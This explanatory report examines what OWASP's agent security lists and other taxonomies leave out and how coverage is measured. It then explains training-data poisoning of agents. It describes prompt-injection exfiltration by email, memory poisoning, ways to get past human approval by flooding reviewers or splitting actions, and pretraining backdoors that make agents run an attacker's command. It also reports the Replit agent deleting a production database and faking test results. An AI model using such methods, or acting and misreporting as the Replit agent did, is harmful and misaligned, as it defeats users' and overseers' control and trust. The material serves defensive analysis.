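# Risks that security lists for AI agents leave out: training, robots and multi-agent systems

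## What are the prioritised lists of threats to AI agents, and how are they made?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, usually by calling software tools. Companies run agents that answer customers, write code, book travel and handle email. An agent that goes wrong can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a bad answer, because it can delete a database or send a confidential file to a stranger. Several security bodies and companies have therefore published lists of the ways that agents fail or are attacked. The best known come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that has published "Top 10" lists of software weaknesses since 2003. Many organisations use these lists as checklists.

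A short list cannot include every risk, and the risks it leaves out depend largely on its intended readers and how its makers chose the entries.

### One attack on one agent

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack on an office assistant that can read and send a worker's email. The attack is a variant of EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. An outsider sends the worker an email with a hidden line asking for a reply that includes the full conversation and any earlier attachments. When the worker later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, the model receives the request and the text of the emails together, and nothing reliably separates instructions from content. Instead of writing the summary, the assistant gathers old messages and attachments and emails them out, without the worker clicking on anything. Ordinary access controls do not stop it because it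 acts with the worker's own permissions.

The functions for reading and sending mail are the agent's tools. The planted line is a prompt injection, meaning text or other input that a model wrongly treats as instructions, which lets an outsider steer it. Many agents also have memory, which is stored text that they reuse later in the same session or in later ones. If the assistant had saved the planted line to memory, the attack could have kept working long afterwards. Sotiropoulos describes such a case in Google's Gemini, where an attacker could influence Gemini's behaviour weeks after the original message. Agents that exchange messages, share data or act in the same environment form a multi-agent system. Two common standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents describe themselves and pass tasks to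 one another.

The email case needs an attacker, but other failures do not. OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) describes a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a real database and then produced false test results. OWASP attributes the loss to poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts. This is an example of a hazard, a system state that can lead to harm with or without an adversary. OWASP has a security background and writes mostly about threats, meaning harm that an adversary could cause, so the Replit case does not fit its categories well.

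### Lists, taxonomies and catalogues of techniques

A prioritised list, such as a Top 10, is a short, ranked selection of threats, meant to direct attention rather than to be complete. A taxonomy sorts risks into categories, with or without ranking them, and can be any length. A catalogue of attack techniques records the specific methods attackers use.

The email attack would fit in all of these. In OWASP's Top 10 for agents, it is an instance of "Agent Goal Hijack". In OWASP's longer guide, it belongs with the threats to an agent's planning and reasoning. A catalogue would record the method itself, which is putting instructions into content that a model will later read.

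The standard catalogue for AI systems is MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American research non-profit MITRE. NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defences against them. OWASP treats both as companions to its own documents and refers readers to them for general threats to AI systems.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

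OWASP released the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and its *Resources Library* lists no newer edition. The names and incidents below come from the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario. The descriptions condense Sotiropoulos's slides, which use the release candidate's wording.

| Entry | What it covers | Incident named at launch |
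|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes the goal that the agent pursues | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or passes on more authority than its task needs | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tampered tool, prompt, model or outside agent brings in harmful behaviour at run time | GitHub MCP exploit |
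| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False material in memory or retrieved documents steers later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Outsiders forge, alter or replay messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents and grows | None |
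| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent's output too far | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these are not theoretical risks. Their announcement supports this well for the six entries with a named incident and less well for the other four. For cascading failures, Sotiropoulos gives a hypothetical example in which a detection agent misreads harmless traffic as a coordinated attack, and defence agents downstream accept the alert and shut down parts of the network. The example is plausible, but the entry rests largely on expert judgement that such failures will happen.

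In a short summary, OWASP (2025) describes the ten entries on its list as the most critical security risks facing autonomous and agentic systems. It offers the list to builders, defenders and decision-makers as "a clear starting point" distilled from a larger body of guidance.

### The longer guide and its boundaries

*Threats and Mitigations*, which OWASP updated to version 1.1 alongside the Top 10, makes up much of that larger body. Its taxonomy groups seventeen threats, T1 to T17, under six questions that a team can ask about its own system. If the answer to a question is yes, the threats under it are relevant.

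| Question about the agent | Threats |
|---|---|
| Does it work out its own steps? | T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation; T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors; T8 Repudiation & Untraceability (nobody can reconstruct what the agent did) |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory Poisoning; T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks (false output feeds on itself and spreads) |
| Does it act through tools or outside systems? | T2 Tool Misuse; T3 Privilege Compromise; T4 Resource Overload; T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks (RCE: remote code execution); T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse; T17 Supply Chain Compromise |
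| Does it depend on authentication? | T9 Identity Spoofing & Impersonation |
| Does it need people to take part? | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop; T15 Human Manipulation |
| Does it consist of several interacting agents? | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning; T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems; T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems |

Reducing seventeen threats to ten entries means merging some and losing the names of others. The Top 10 has no entry titled Resource Overload or Repudiation & Untraceability, though broader entries may cover parts of both. The documents also classify the same incidents differently. The longer guide uses two incidents as examples of supply chain attacks: the Replit deletion, and the planting of a destructive prompt in the code repository of Amazon's Q assistant. The announcement of the Top 10 uses Replit as an example of rogue agents and Amazon Q as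 an example of tool misuse. Categories this loose make it hard to say that a list omits a threat, since a generous reader can usually find an entry that comes close.

OWASP limits its longer guide to agents based on large language models (LLMs). It defines an agent as a software system that perceives its environment, reasons about it and acts on its own to reach objectives. The guide is for "builders and defenders of agentic applications", including developers, architects, platform and quality engineers, and security professionals. It leaves out threats that are not specific to agents because other documents already cover them. OWASP names MITRE ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2, its own AI Exchange, and its Top 10 lists for web applications, programming interfaces and LLM applications.

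The longer guide relies heavily on that last list, the LLM Top 10. It refers readers there for weaknesses in the databases from which many agents retrieve documents, and for data poisoning, which is tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The only poisoning the guide covers itself is that of an agent's live memory and messages. Version 1.1 is inconsistent about the supply chain. In one passage OWASP says it added no new threat for it because the LLM Top 10 already covers it, but a few pages later the guide lists T17, Supply Chain Compromise. The earlier passage is presumably left over from before OWASP added T17.

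Robots are a borderline case, because the definition covers software but a few examples in the guide involve physical devices, such as agents that manage smart-home devices and a simulated military drone. Sotiropoulos devoted a slide to a humanoid robot, on sale from $5,900, that runs on a language model and that another agent could control through a programming interface. People who lead the work on the Top 10 clearly know about such machines, so a lack of detailed robot entries would reflect a choice of scope rather than ignorance.

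### How OWASP picks the entries

OWASP relied on experts for its agentic list. OWASP (2025) reports more than a year of work, with input from more than 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors, thousands of comments and a review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft's AI red team and Amazon Web Services. The public consultation reached banks, Airbus, and British cybersecurity and financial authorities. Sotiropoulos describes the aim as an evidence-driven update that combines real incidents with expert views. Neither he nor the announcement gives numerical weights for the two.

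OWASP published a new edition of the LLM Top 10 in August 2026. In its press release, OWASP (2026) says the team tested the community's expertise against thousands of real incidents, but it doesn't say how much weight the expertise and the incidents each received. Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes counted for roughly 75% and incident data for 25%. It says the data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

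The reported weights do not come with a formula. Suppose, for illustration, that each risk gets a vote score and an incident score between 0 and 1, and that the total is a plain weighted average:

total = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

A risk with the best possible vote and no recorded incidents then scores 0.75, while one with the worst possible vote and the fullest incident record scores 0.25. Going from no incidents to the fullest record adds as much to the score as moving up a third of the voting scale. This can decide which risks near the cutoff make the list. For example, a risk with a vote of 0.5 and no incidents scores 0.375, so it would lose its place to a risk with a vote of 0.3 and an incident score of 0.8, which scores 0.425.

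A risk can therefore make the list even if few incidents have been recorded. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out that prompt injection came first for the third year running despite relatively few recorded incidents. Votes put it there. Other rankings changed considerably. Going by the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) rose from sixth to third and misinformation from ninth to seventh, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. Michael Bargury, a security executive who sat on the review board for the agentic list, says in OWASP's release that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on excessive agency. They did not always agree, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the list's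 makers as having learned more from the disagreements than from the agreements.

### What tends to fall below the cut

This method is most likely to miss risks that have few recorded incidents and little support from voters, and the two tend to go together. An incident enters a public database only if somebody notices it, traces it to an AI system and reports it. Even then, about 14% of the incidents in the 2026 collection had too little detail to classify. A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Until then there is nothing to report, and afterwards the victim may see only a strange output. An injury from a robot is more likely to be recorded as a workplace accident than to enter a software vulnerability database. Practitioners vote on what they have met, and most of them work on business software. Votes and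 incident counts therefore draw on much the same experience, so combining them corrects less than it seems to.

The Top 10 also favours threats that its readers can act on, because OWASP promises them mitigations that they can carry out. Those readers build applications, usually on a model that another company trained, and some threats in OWASP's longer guide are harder for them to address. For T7, Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors, the first mitigation is to train models to recognise and refuse harmful tasks, which a team that uses a model through an API cannot do thoroughly. OWASP adds that the threat is at an early stage and that Anthropic and OpenAI have published some work on it. For T13, OWASP notes that no cryptographic method yet exists to attest that a language model is intact, and recommends controlled hosting, regular testing and monitoring instead. The guide's table of seventeen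 threats has room for such entries, but in a list of ten each would displace a threat that readers could fix soon. Misalignment still reached the Top 10 as part of ASI10.

Much of what one list omits appears in another. Data and model poisoning is fifth in the 2026 LLM Top 10, and OWASP has a separate guide to securing training and fine-tuning pipelines. A coverage gap can therefore be a risk that a list does not name, names too broadly to act on, or leaves to another document. Training data risks fall mostly into the last group, but a team that reads only the agentic Top 10 may be no better informed about them than if nobody had written about them.

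### Microsoft's taxonomy and its revision

Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems in April 2025. The team based it on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling across several companies and some early experience. It added seven categories in June 2026 after a year of attacking deployed agents, as *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* explains.

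Several additions follow from technology that had spread in the meantime:

- **Computer-use agent visual attack.** Agents that look at a screen and operate it as a person would moved from research into production. An attacker can steer them with text too small for a person to read, elements outside the visible part of the screen, or instructions inside an image. The first version had almost nothing on this.
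- **MCP and plugin abuse.** The first version had a category for compromised functions, but it predated the adoption of MCP as the usual standard. The new category includes poisoned tool descriptions and malicious servers that override trusted ones.
- **Agentic supply chain compromise.** Agents had begun to read tool definitions, in ordinary language, from third-party registries. A tampered component can now carry instructions where it once had to carry malicious code. Microsoft points to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, in which an early audit found 512 vulnerabilities and whose marketplace held 336 malicious plugins.
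- **Inter-agent trust escalation.** Where agents delegate work to each other, a compromised one can claim a false identity or inflated permissions, and the agent that hands out the work may not check.

Microsoft made *goal hijacking* a separate category because the first version covered the compromise of an agent but did not sufficiently separate how an attacker gets in from what the attacker wants. Instructions that look like part of the task can redirect an agent's final goal without taking over the whole agent.

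Two categories remain. In *session context contamination*, an attacker introduces material early in a long session that biases later steps, and no single step sets off a safety control. The testers found this highly effective and hard to detect. In *capability and architecture disclosure*, the agent reveals its tool names, the structure of its instructions or the rule that triggers human approval. Such a leak is mostly an embarrassment in a chatbot, but in an agent it shows an attacker how the system is built. The testers often got this information just by asking, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on it.

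Microsoft reports that the year's work confirmed some of its original predictions, falsified others and exposed unforeseen failures. This is one company's account of its own tests, and it describes frequencies in words rather than counts. The failure that the testers exploited most consistently was the bypass of human approval. They wore reviewers down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. OWASP's longer guide lists this threat as T10, but the nearest title in the agentic Top 10, ASI09, concerns people who trust an agent too much. A reviewer worn down by requests may approve one without trusting the agent at all, so a team that works from the title alone could easily train its staff to be more sceptical without reducing the number of requests.

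### The case for keeping lists short

A ten-entry list is useful because few development teams will read all of OWASP's longer guidance before they ship. That guidance includes a document that maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to the controls in other frameworks, and a twelve-part data-security playbook. Sotiropoulos narrows the ten further according to the kind of system. For an assistant that a vendor supplies and contains, he directs attention to ASI01, ASI06 and ASI09. For agents spread across several organisations, he picks ASI03, ASI04, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI10.

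OWASP made the same trade-off in the longer guide. It recommended that practitioners look at MAESTRO, a method that examines an agent system layer by layer and also covers traditional machine-learning threats. But it did not build the guide on that method, partly because the method covers more than agents and partly because formal methods can deter newcomers. A short list also gives people who rarely talk to each other a shared vocabulary. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this as one of the main uses of the Top 10, which lets security leaders and business teams discuss the same risks when they plan a project.

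Perhaps the best argument for the Top 10 is that its controls may also protect against threats it doesn't list. It promotes "least agency", the principle that an agent should have only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM Top 10, argues in OWASP's release that security should assume AI will sometimes fail, and should put enforceable limits on what a system can access, decide and do. An agent that cannot reach the payroll database cannot leak it, whether the cause of the failure is a planted email, a backdoor from training or something nobody has yet described. These limits protect less when the permitted action is itself dangerous, as with a robot arm that has to move to be useful.

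All this assumes that readers treat a list as "a place to start", the phrase OWASP uses for the Top 10. Microsoft similarly calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", meaning that a team should ask whether and how each category could occur in its own system. But other incentives encourage teams to use the lists as checklists. OWASP launched the Top 10 with an "Adoption Challenge" that offers recognition and certification to organisations that put it into practice. Its library also includes a two-way mapping between the ten entries and the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. An auditor who works from that mapping will ask about the ten entries, and a team short of time will prepare only for those questions.

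## How can the coverage of a list be measured?

A team that works from a Top 10 needs to know how much the list leaves out. The usual way to estimate this is to write a reference set, meaning a long inventory of the risks that a complete list would address. Someone then scores the list against every item in the inventory and reports the share that it covers:

coverage = items that reach the pass mark ÷ all items in the reference set

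Calculating a list's coverage is easy, but it is hard to decide what belongs in the reference set and what counts as covered. Either decision can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### Three kinds of gap

A list can omit a risk, name it too broadly or leave it to another document, and these three kinds of coverage gap call for different treatment. An entry is too broad if a team could follow all its recommendations and remain as exposed to the risk as before.

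A scorer can give each risk 0 if the list omits it, 1 if the list names it too broadly, and 2 if the list describes it well enough to act on. If the list assigns a risk to another document, the list scores 0 for that risk, and the scorer grades the other document's treatment of it on the same scale in a separate column. Giving credit for the reference alone would reward a list even when the other document handles the risk badly.

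The table applies this scale to OWASP's agentic Top 10, using five risks as examples. The last column also counts OWASP's longer guide and its LLM Top 10.

| Risk | Treatment in the agentic Top 10 | List alone | With companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text redirects the agent | Has its own entry | 2 | 2 |
| A tampered tool description misleads the agent | Part of the supply chain entry | 2 | 2 |
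| A flood of requests wears down a human reviewer | Falls under a broad entry on misplaced trust | 1 | 2 |
| Tampered training data changes the model's behaviour | Left to the LLM Top 10 | 0 | 2 |
| A robot arm hits a worker because the model misjudged a distance | None | 0 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 2, the Top 10 alone covers two of the five risks, or 40%. Lowering the pass mark to 1 raises that to 60%, and counting the companion documents raises it to 80%. A coverage figure therefore means little without the pass mark and the names of the documents the scorer read.

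### The 193-item comparison

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty applied this method to 16 security and governance frameworks in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026). They wrote the study for Crew Scaler, a small research organisation, in response to a request for information from NIST. They describe it as the first such comparison for multi-agent systems.

The team began with an 86-chapter technical description of how production agent systems work. A generative AI model then proposed ways to attack each component in turn, producing about 1,700 candidate threats. A human expert reviewed these, and the team organised the results into 193 main items in nine categories. Each framework received a score for each item: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. A framework counts as covering an item if it scores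 at least 2.

| Category | Items | Best framework | Its mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO toolkit | 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, CDAO toolkit and MITRE ATLAS (tie) | 2.14 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO toolkit | 1.68 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.09 |
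| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA framework | 1.83 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.06 |

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative covered the most items, at 65.3%. ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model by two Amazon Web Services authors, and a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) tied for second at 62.2%. MITRE ATLAS covered 52.8% and NIST's risk management framework 48.7%. The lowest score was 6.2%.

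Across all 16 frameworks, non-determinism was the worst-covered category, with a mean score of 1.231. An agent is non-deterministic if it can act differently when given the same input twice, which makes testing unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds in 0.1% of runs. A team that tried it 100 times would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it work, and would need roughly 3,000 tries for a 95% chance. Data leakage was the second-worst covered, at 1.340. It includes leaks through unusual channels, such as leftover data in a graphics processor's memory or the timing of a model's responses. Memory poisoning was the best-covered category, at 1.578.

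### Does any framework cover most of a category?

According to the study's abstract, no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. This seems to contradict the study's main result, that OWASP covers 65.3% of all the items. Under the study's own definition of coverage, the two cannot both be true, because the overall share is a weighted average of the nine category shares and cannot reach 65.3% if all nine are 50% or less.

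The category scores confirm this. OWASP averages 2.16 over the 19 identity items, for a total of about 41 points, which is 22 above the minimum possible total of 19. Each item can add at most two of those 22 points, so at least 11 of the 19 items (58%) scored 2 or more. The claim also fails if "coverage" means a mean score of 2, which the abstract gives as the expected minimum, because OWASP averages 2 or more in several categories.

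The claim probably comes from a different finding. Nguyen and colleagues also averaged each category's scores over all 16 frameworks, and no category reached 1.6, the level at which they say a majority of frameworks provide meaningful coverage. These averages describe the frameworks as a group, so one framework could still do much better than the rest. The 1.6 threshold is also a loose guide, because a mean alone cannot show whether most frameworks cover most of a category. A mean of 1.578 could arise if 58% of the scores were 2 and the rest were 1, or if 29% were 3 and the rest were 1.

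### What the 65.3% is worth

OWASP's 65.3% means that it covers 126 of the 193 items, but 98 of those received only moderate or indirect coverage. The other 28 scored 3. If the pass mark were 3, OWASP's coverage would be 14.5%.

A score of 2 can mean little in practice. An accountability framework that the US Government Accountability Office published in 2021 scored 2 on 79 items, for a coverage of 40.9%. Nguyen and colleagues themselves write that the framework provides no specific technical controls. It requires an agency to monitor its systems and keep records, which is relevant to many threats but would not help an engineer stop any particular one.

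The scale also starts at 1, so a framework that never mentions a risk gets the same score as one that mentions it in passing. The study therefore cannot distinguish risks that a framework omits from those it names too broadly. The scale has no grade for risks that a framework assigns to another document.

The 65.3% is the coverage of all OWASP's agentic work, which the study treats as a suite of five documents, not of the Top 10 alone. A team that reads only the ten entries has less guidance than that, but the study doesn't measure how much less.

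The reference set also has problems. A language model proposed the threats, so the set depends on what that model generated from a particular description of agent systems. One person, a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI, did the first expert review. A reviewer can remove threats that make no sense, but is much less likely to notice threats that the model never proposed. One of the ten parts of the source material is about an NVIDIA software framework, and many of the threats concern NVIDIA products, which a general list such as OWASP's would have little reason to discuss. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the items are plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities.

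The 193 items count equally but differ greatly in size. Each is a heading with threats listed beneath it. The threats under one workflow heading are numbered up to 149, while a heading about CrewAI, a software package for building teams of agents, has only one. Four headings in the non-determinism category are for particular software packages, and a framework that avoids naming products will tend to score badly on all four. The low score for non-determinism may therefore be partly due to how the team divided the category.

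Of the 193 items, five scored 1 in every framework. Two concern non-determinism in specialised planning methods, one data leaks from such a method, and one the exploitation of efficiency settings. The fifth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", seems too open-ended for any framework to have given specific guidance on it.

These weaknesses matter most where the scores are close. OWASP leads the two frameworks in second place by six items out of 193, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report in their account of the method who assigned the scores or how often two scorers agreed. They take OWASP's entry on human-agent trust to include decision fatigue, but the entry scores only 1 for that problem in the table of five risks above. A few differences in interpretation like this one could reorder the top three, but they could not plausibly close the gap between OWASP and the framework at 6.2%.

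### What the study cannot settle

The study provides little evidence about two of the areas where the lists may be weakest, one of which is training. To avoid repeating what NIST had published, the prompts required the model to explain why each threat differed from risks already documented for single AI systems. NIST AI 100-2 covers data poisoning and backdoors at length, so the prompts steered the model away from the ordinary forms of both. Some training threats were still included in a multi-agent form, such as a backdoor in one model that several agents share. Nguyen and colleagues also note that OWASP has gaps on reinforcement learning that continues after deployment. But because the reference set excludes most training risks, it can't be used to measure how many of them a list omits.

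The same instruction puts NIST at a disadvantage, because NIST's score of 48.7% comes from an inventory that was meant to leave out what NIST had already covered.

Physical systems are the other area. None of the nine categories is for robots, vehicles or other machines, and the chapters the model worked from describe software. A list could therefore ignore robots completely without doing worse in this comparison.

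### The denominator problem

A list's coverage is the share of a reference set that the list includes, so it depends on what the writer of the reference set chose to put in it. In *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), for example, Ant Group's AI Security Lab used three OWASP lists as reference sets and compared its own taxonomy of 185 risk variants with them. The lab wrote the taxonomy for a guardrail it had built, which is a filter that reads a user's request or an agent's response and blocks it if it looks dangerous. The taxonomy lists the risks the filter should detect.

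| Reference set | Items covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (the edition before the current one) | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| OWASP Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 6 of 10 | 60% |

The taxonomy is the same in every row, and the two agentic documents both come from OWASP and deal with the same subject. The longer guide has eight covered items, compared with six in the agentic Top 10, but its percentage is lower because the number of uncovered items rises from four to nine. If OWASP merged three of those nine threats into one, coverage would rise to 8 of 15, or 53%, although the filter would not stop any more threats than before.

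The lab deliberately included only risks that a filter can detect from a single message, because such a filter is fast and easy to deploy widely. This choice excludes failures that spread between agents, weaknesses in a system's architecture or governance, and false statements that result from a model's limited ability. A buyer learns more from these exclusions than from any of the three percentages, because they show which other defences the system needs. The lab's own test set covers all 185 variants of its taxonomy. It is useful for checking the filter, but it can't be used to find risks that the taxonomy left out.

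A list's coverage depends on the reference set it is measured against, and no neutral set exists. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) counts at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk. One of these, AIR 2024, has 314 types of risk, and the MIT AI Risk Repository has more than 1,700. If each entry in a Top 10 matched exactly one item in a reference set, the list would cover about 5% of the 193 items in Nguyen and colleagues' study, 3% of AIR 2024 and less than 1% of the MIT repository.

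Such figures are unfair to a prioritised list, which is meant to contain the most important risks. One remedy is to weight each item by importance and divide the total weight of the covered items by the total weight of all items. If ten of the 193 items carried half the weight, a list that covered only those ten would score 50% instead of 5%. But somebody has to assign the weights, which brings back the disagreement about priorities that the list's makers had to resolve.

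### Scorers with a framework of their own

The choice of denominator matters especially when the scorer has a competing product. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue that existing frameworks, including OWASP's Top 10 lists, each cover "only slices" of the risks. They compare MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP, industry guidelines and Cisco's own framework on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven. OWASP gets a "yes" for AI security, a "partial" for lifecycle scope, for multi-agent systems and tools, and for the supply chain, and a "no" for content safety, for handling several kinds of media, and for combining everything in one scheme.

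The criticism of OWASP is partly fair, because its Top 10 lists are narrow by design and it spreads its guidance over many documents. But Cisco has in effect graded its competitors on how closely they resemble its own framework. The seven dimensions closely match the principles behind that framework, which include combining security with content safety, following the AI lifecycle and covering several media. The comparison also puts OWASP's documents into one column, so a reader cannot tell whether "partial" means that OWASP omits a risk or that it covers the risk in only some of its lists.

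A perfect score on these dimensions does not mean complete coverage either. Chang and colleagues write that their framework can extend to humanoid robots and wearable devices, but their comparison has no rows for physical systems or for failures that arise in training without an attacker. With those rows, Cisco might not have scored "yes" on everything.

### Recording matches instead of counting them

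Eticas, which audits AI systems, has a taxonomy with 70 subcategories of risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map these to 18 external frameworks and record how well each pair matches, which is more informative than a plain yes or no. For the leakage of personal data, they list exact matches in four frameworks, including the AIUC-1 certification standard and IBM's AI Risk Atlas. They also list close matches in two more, and a narrow match with a provision on confidentiality attacks in the EU's AI Act. An auditor can see from the "narrow" label that complying with that provision may not address the whole risk.

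The taxonomy also separates each risk from the mechanisms that produce it. Personal data can leak because a model reveals something a user typed earlier, because it repeats something from its training data, or because one customer's data reaches another. Eticas had tests for the first two mechanisms but not the third, which it recorded as an empty slot so that an auditor can see the test is missing. A plain coverage score would have hidden this gap because the taxonomy names the risk.

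Even a good match shows only that a framework names a risk, not how large the risk is in a particular system. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published test results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when given no example of such a disclosure, in 51% after one example, and in 84% after three. All seven frameworks address this risk in some form, but a team could not have used their entries to determine which of those three figures applied to its own system.

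Eticas has a commercial interest too. It publishes its established categories but keeps most of its tests and severity thresholds private, so outsiders can check its mapping more easily than its grades. The mapping also shows a gap that depends little on the counting method. Galdon Clavell and colleagues made agentic AI a separate category and found that the major regulations date from before companies began to deploy agents.

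## How can tampered training data reach a deployed agent?

The 193-item comparison cannot show how well the lists deal with data poisoning. Judging that requires knowing how the attack works and who can stop it.

### From a planted page to a command

A language model learns in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, most of it from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes it on a smaller set of examples. For an agent, these examples are often traces, step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did during a task. Many developers also train on feedback, such as people's preferences between two answers.

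An attacker can tamper with any of these sets, for example by publishing pages that a web crawler will collect or by offering traces for others to train on. If enough of the material links a trigger to an action, the model learns the link as it learns everything else. No line of code contains the rule, and the model behaves normally in tests that lack the trigger. The developer then gives the model tools and a user's permissions. When the trigger later appears in a web page, an email or a file name, the agent carries out the action.

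A backdoor in a chatbot can only change the text that a person reads. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that a backdoor in an agent can also affect planning, tool calls, commands and memory, or send data out. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues taught a model a single fixed command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time after deployment, so one rule learned in training gives the attacker continuing access to whatever the agent's permissions allow. The attacker may not need a suspicious command. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoored agents that leak data through their use of tools.

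### How many documents does an attacker need?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger models, which train on more data, would take more documents to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data at random. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

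With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The share of the data that the poison takes up is

share = documents × tokens per document ÷ training tokens

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed count with the older assumption of a fixed percentage, set here at 0.1%. The last row is hypothetical and far outside the range that Souly and colleagues tested.

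| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |
| Hypothetical large model | 10 trillion | 0.000004% | About 6 million |

If the count stays constant, a larger data set makes the attack easier, because the attacker has more places to put the same 250 documents. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

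Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and they leave agentic backdoors to future work. Anthropic, which took part in the study, adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

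That difficulty may be smaller than it sounds. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set.

### Does the backdoor survive the making of an agent?

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors could survive safety training. The researchers had inserted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, so the work left open whether an outsider could insert such backdoors through the public web.

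Hu and colleagues answered that question for small models. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal, in three further training stages, all on clean data: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions and training favours those that score higher.

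The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. One version used a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent will read it. The other used an ordinary file path containing the name of a particular company, which can occur on the victim's machine without any action by the attacker. After all the clean training, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. The file path succeeded less often in smaller models, at 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest.

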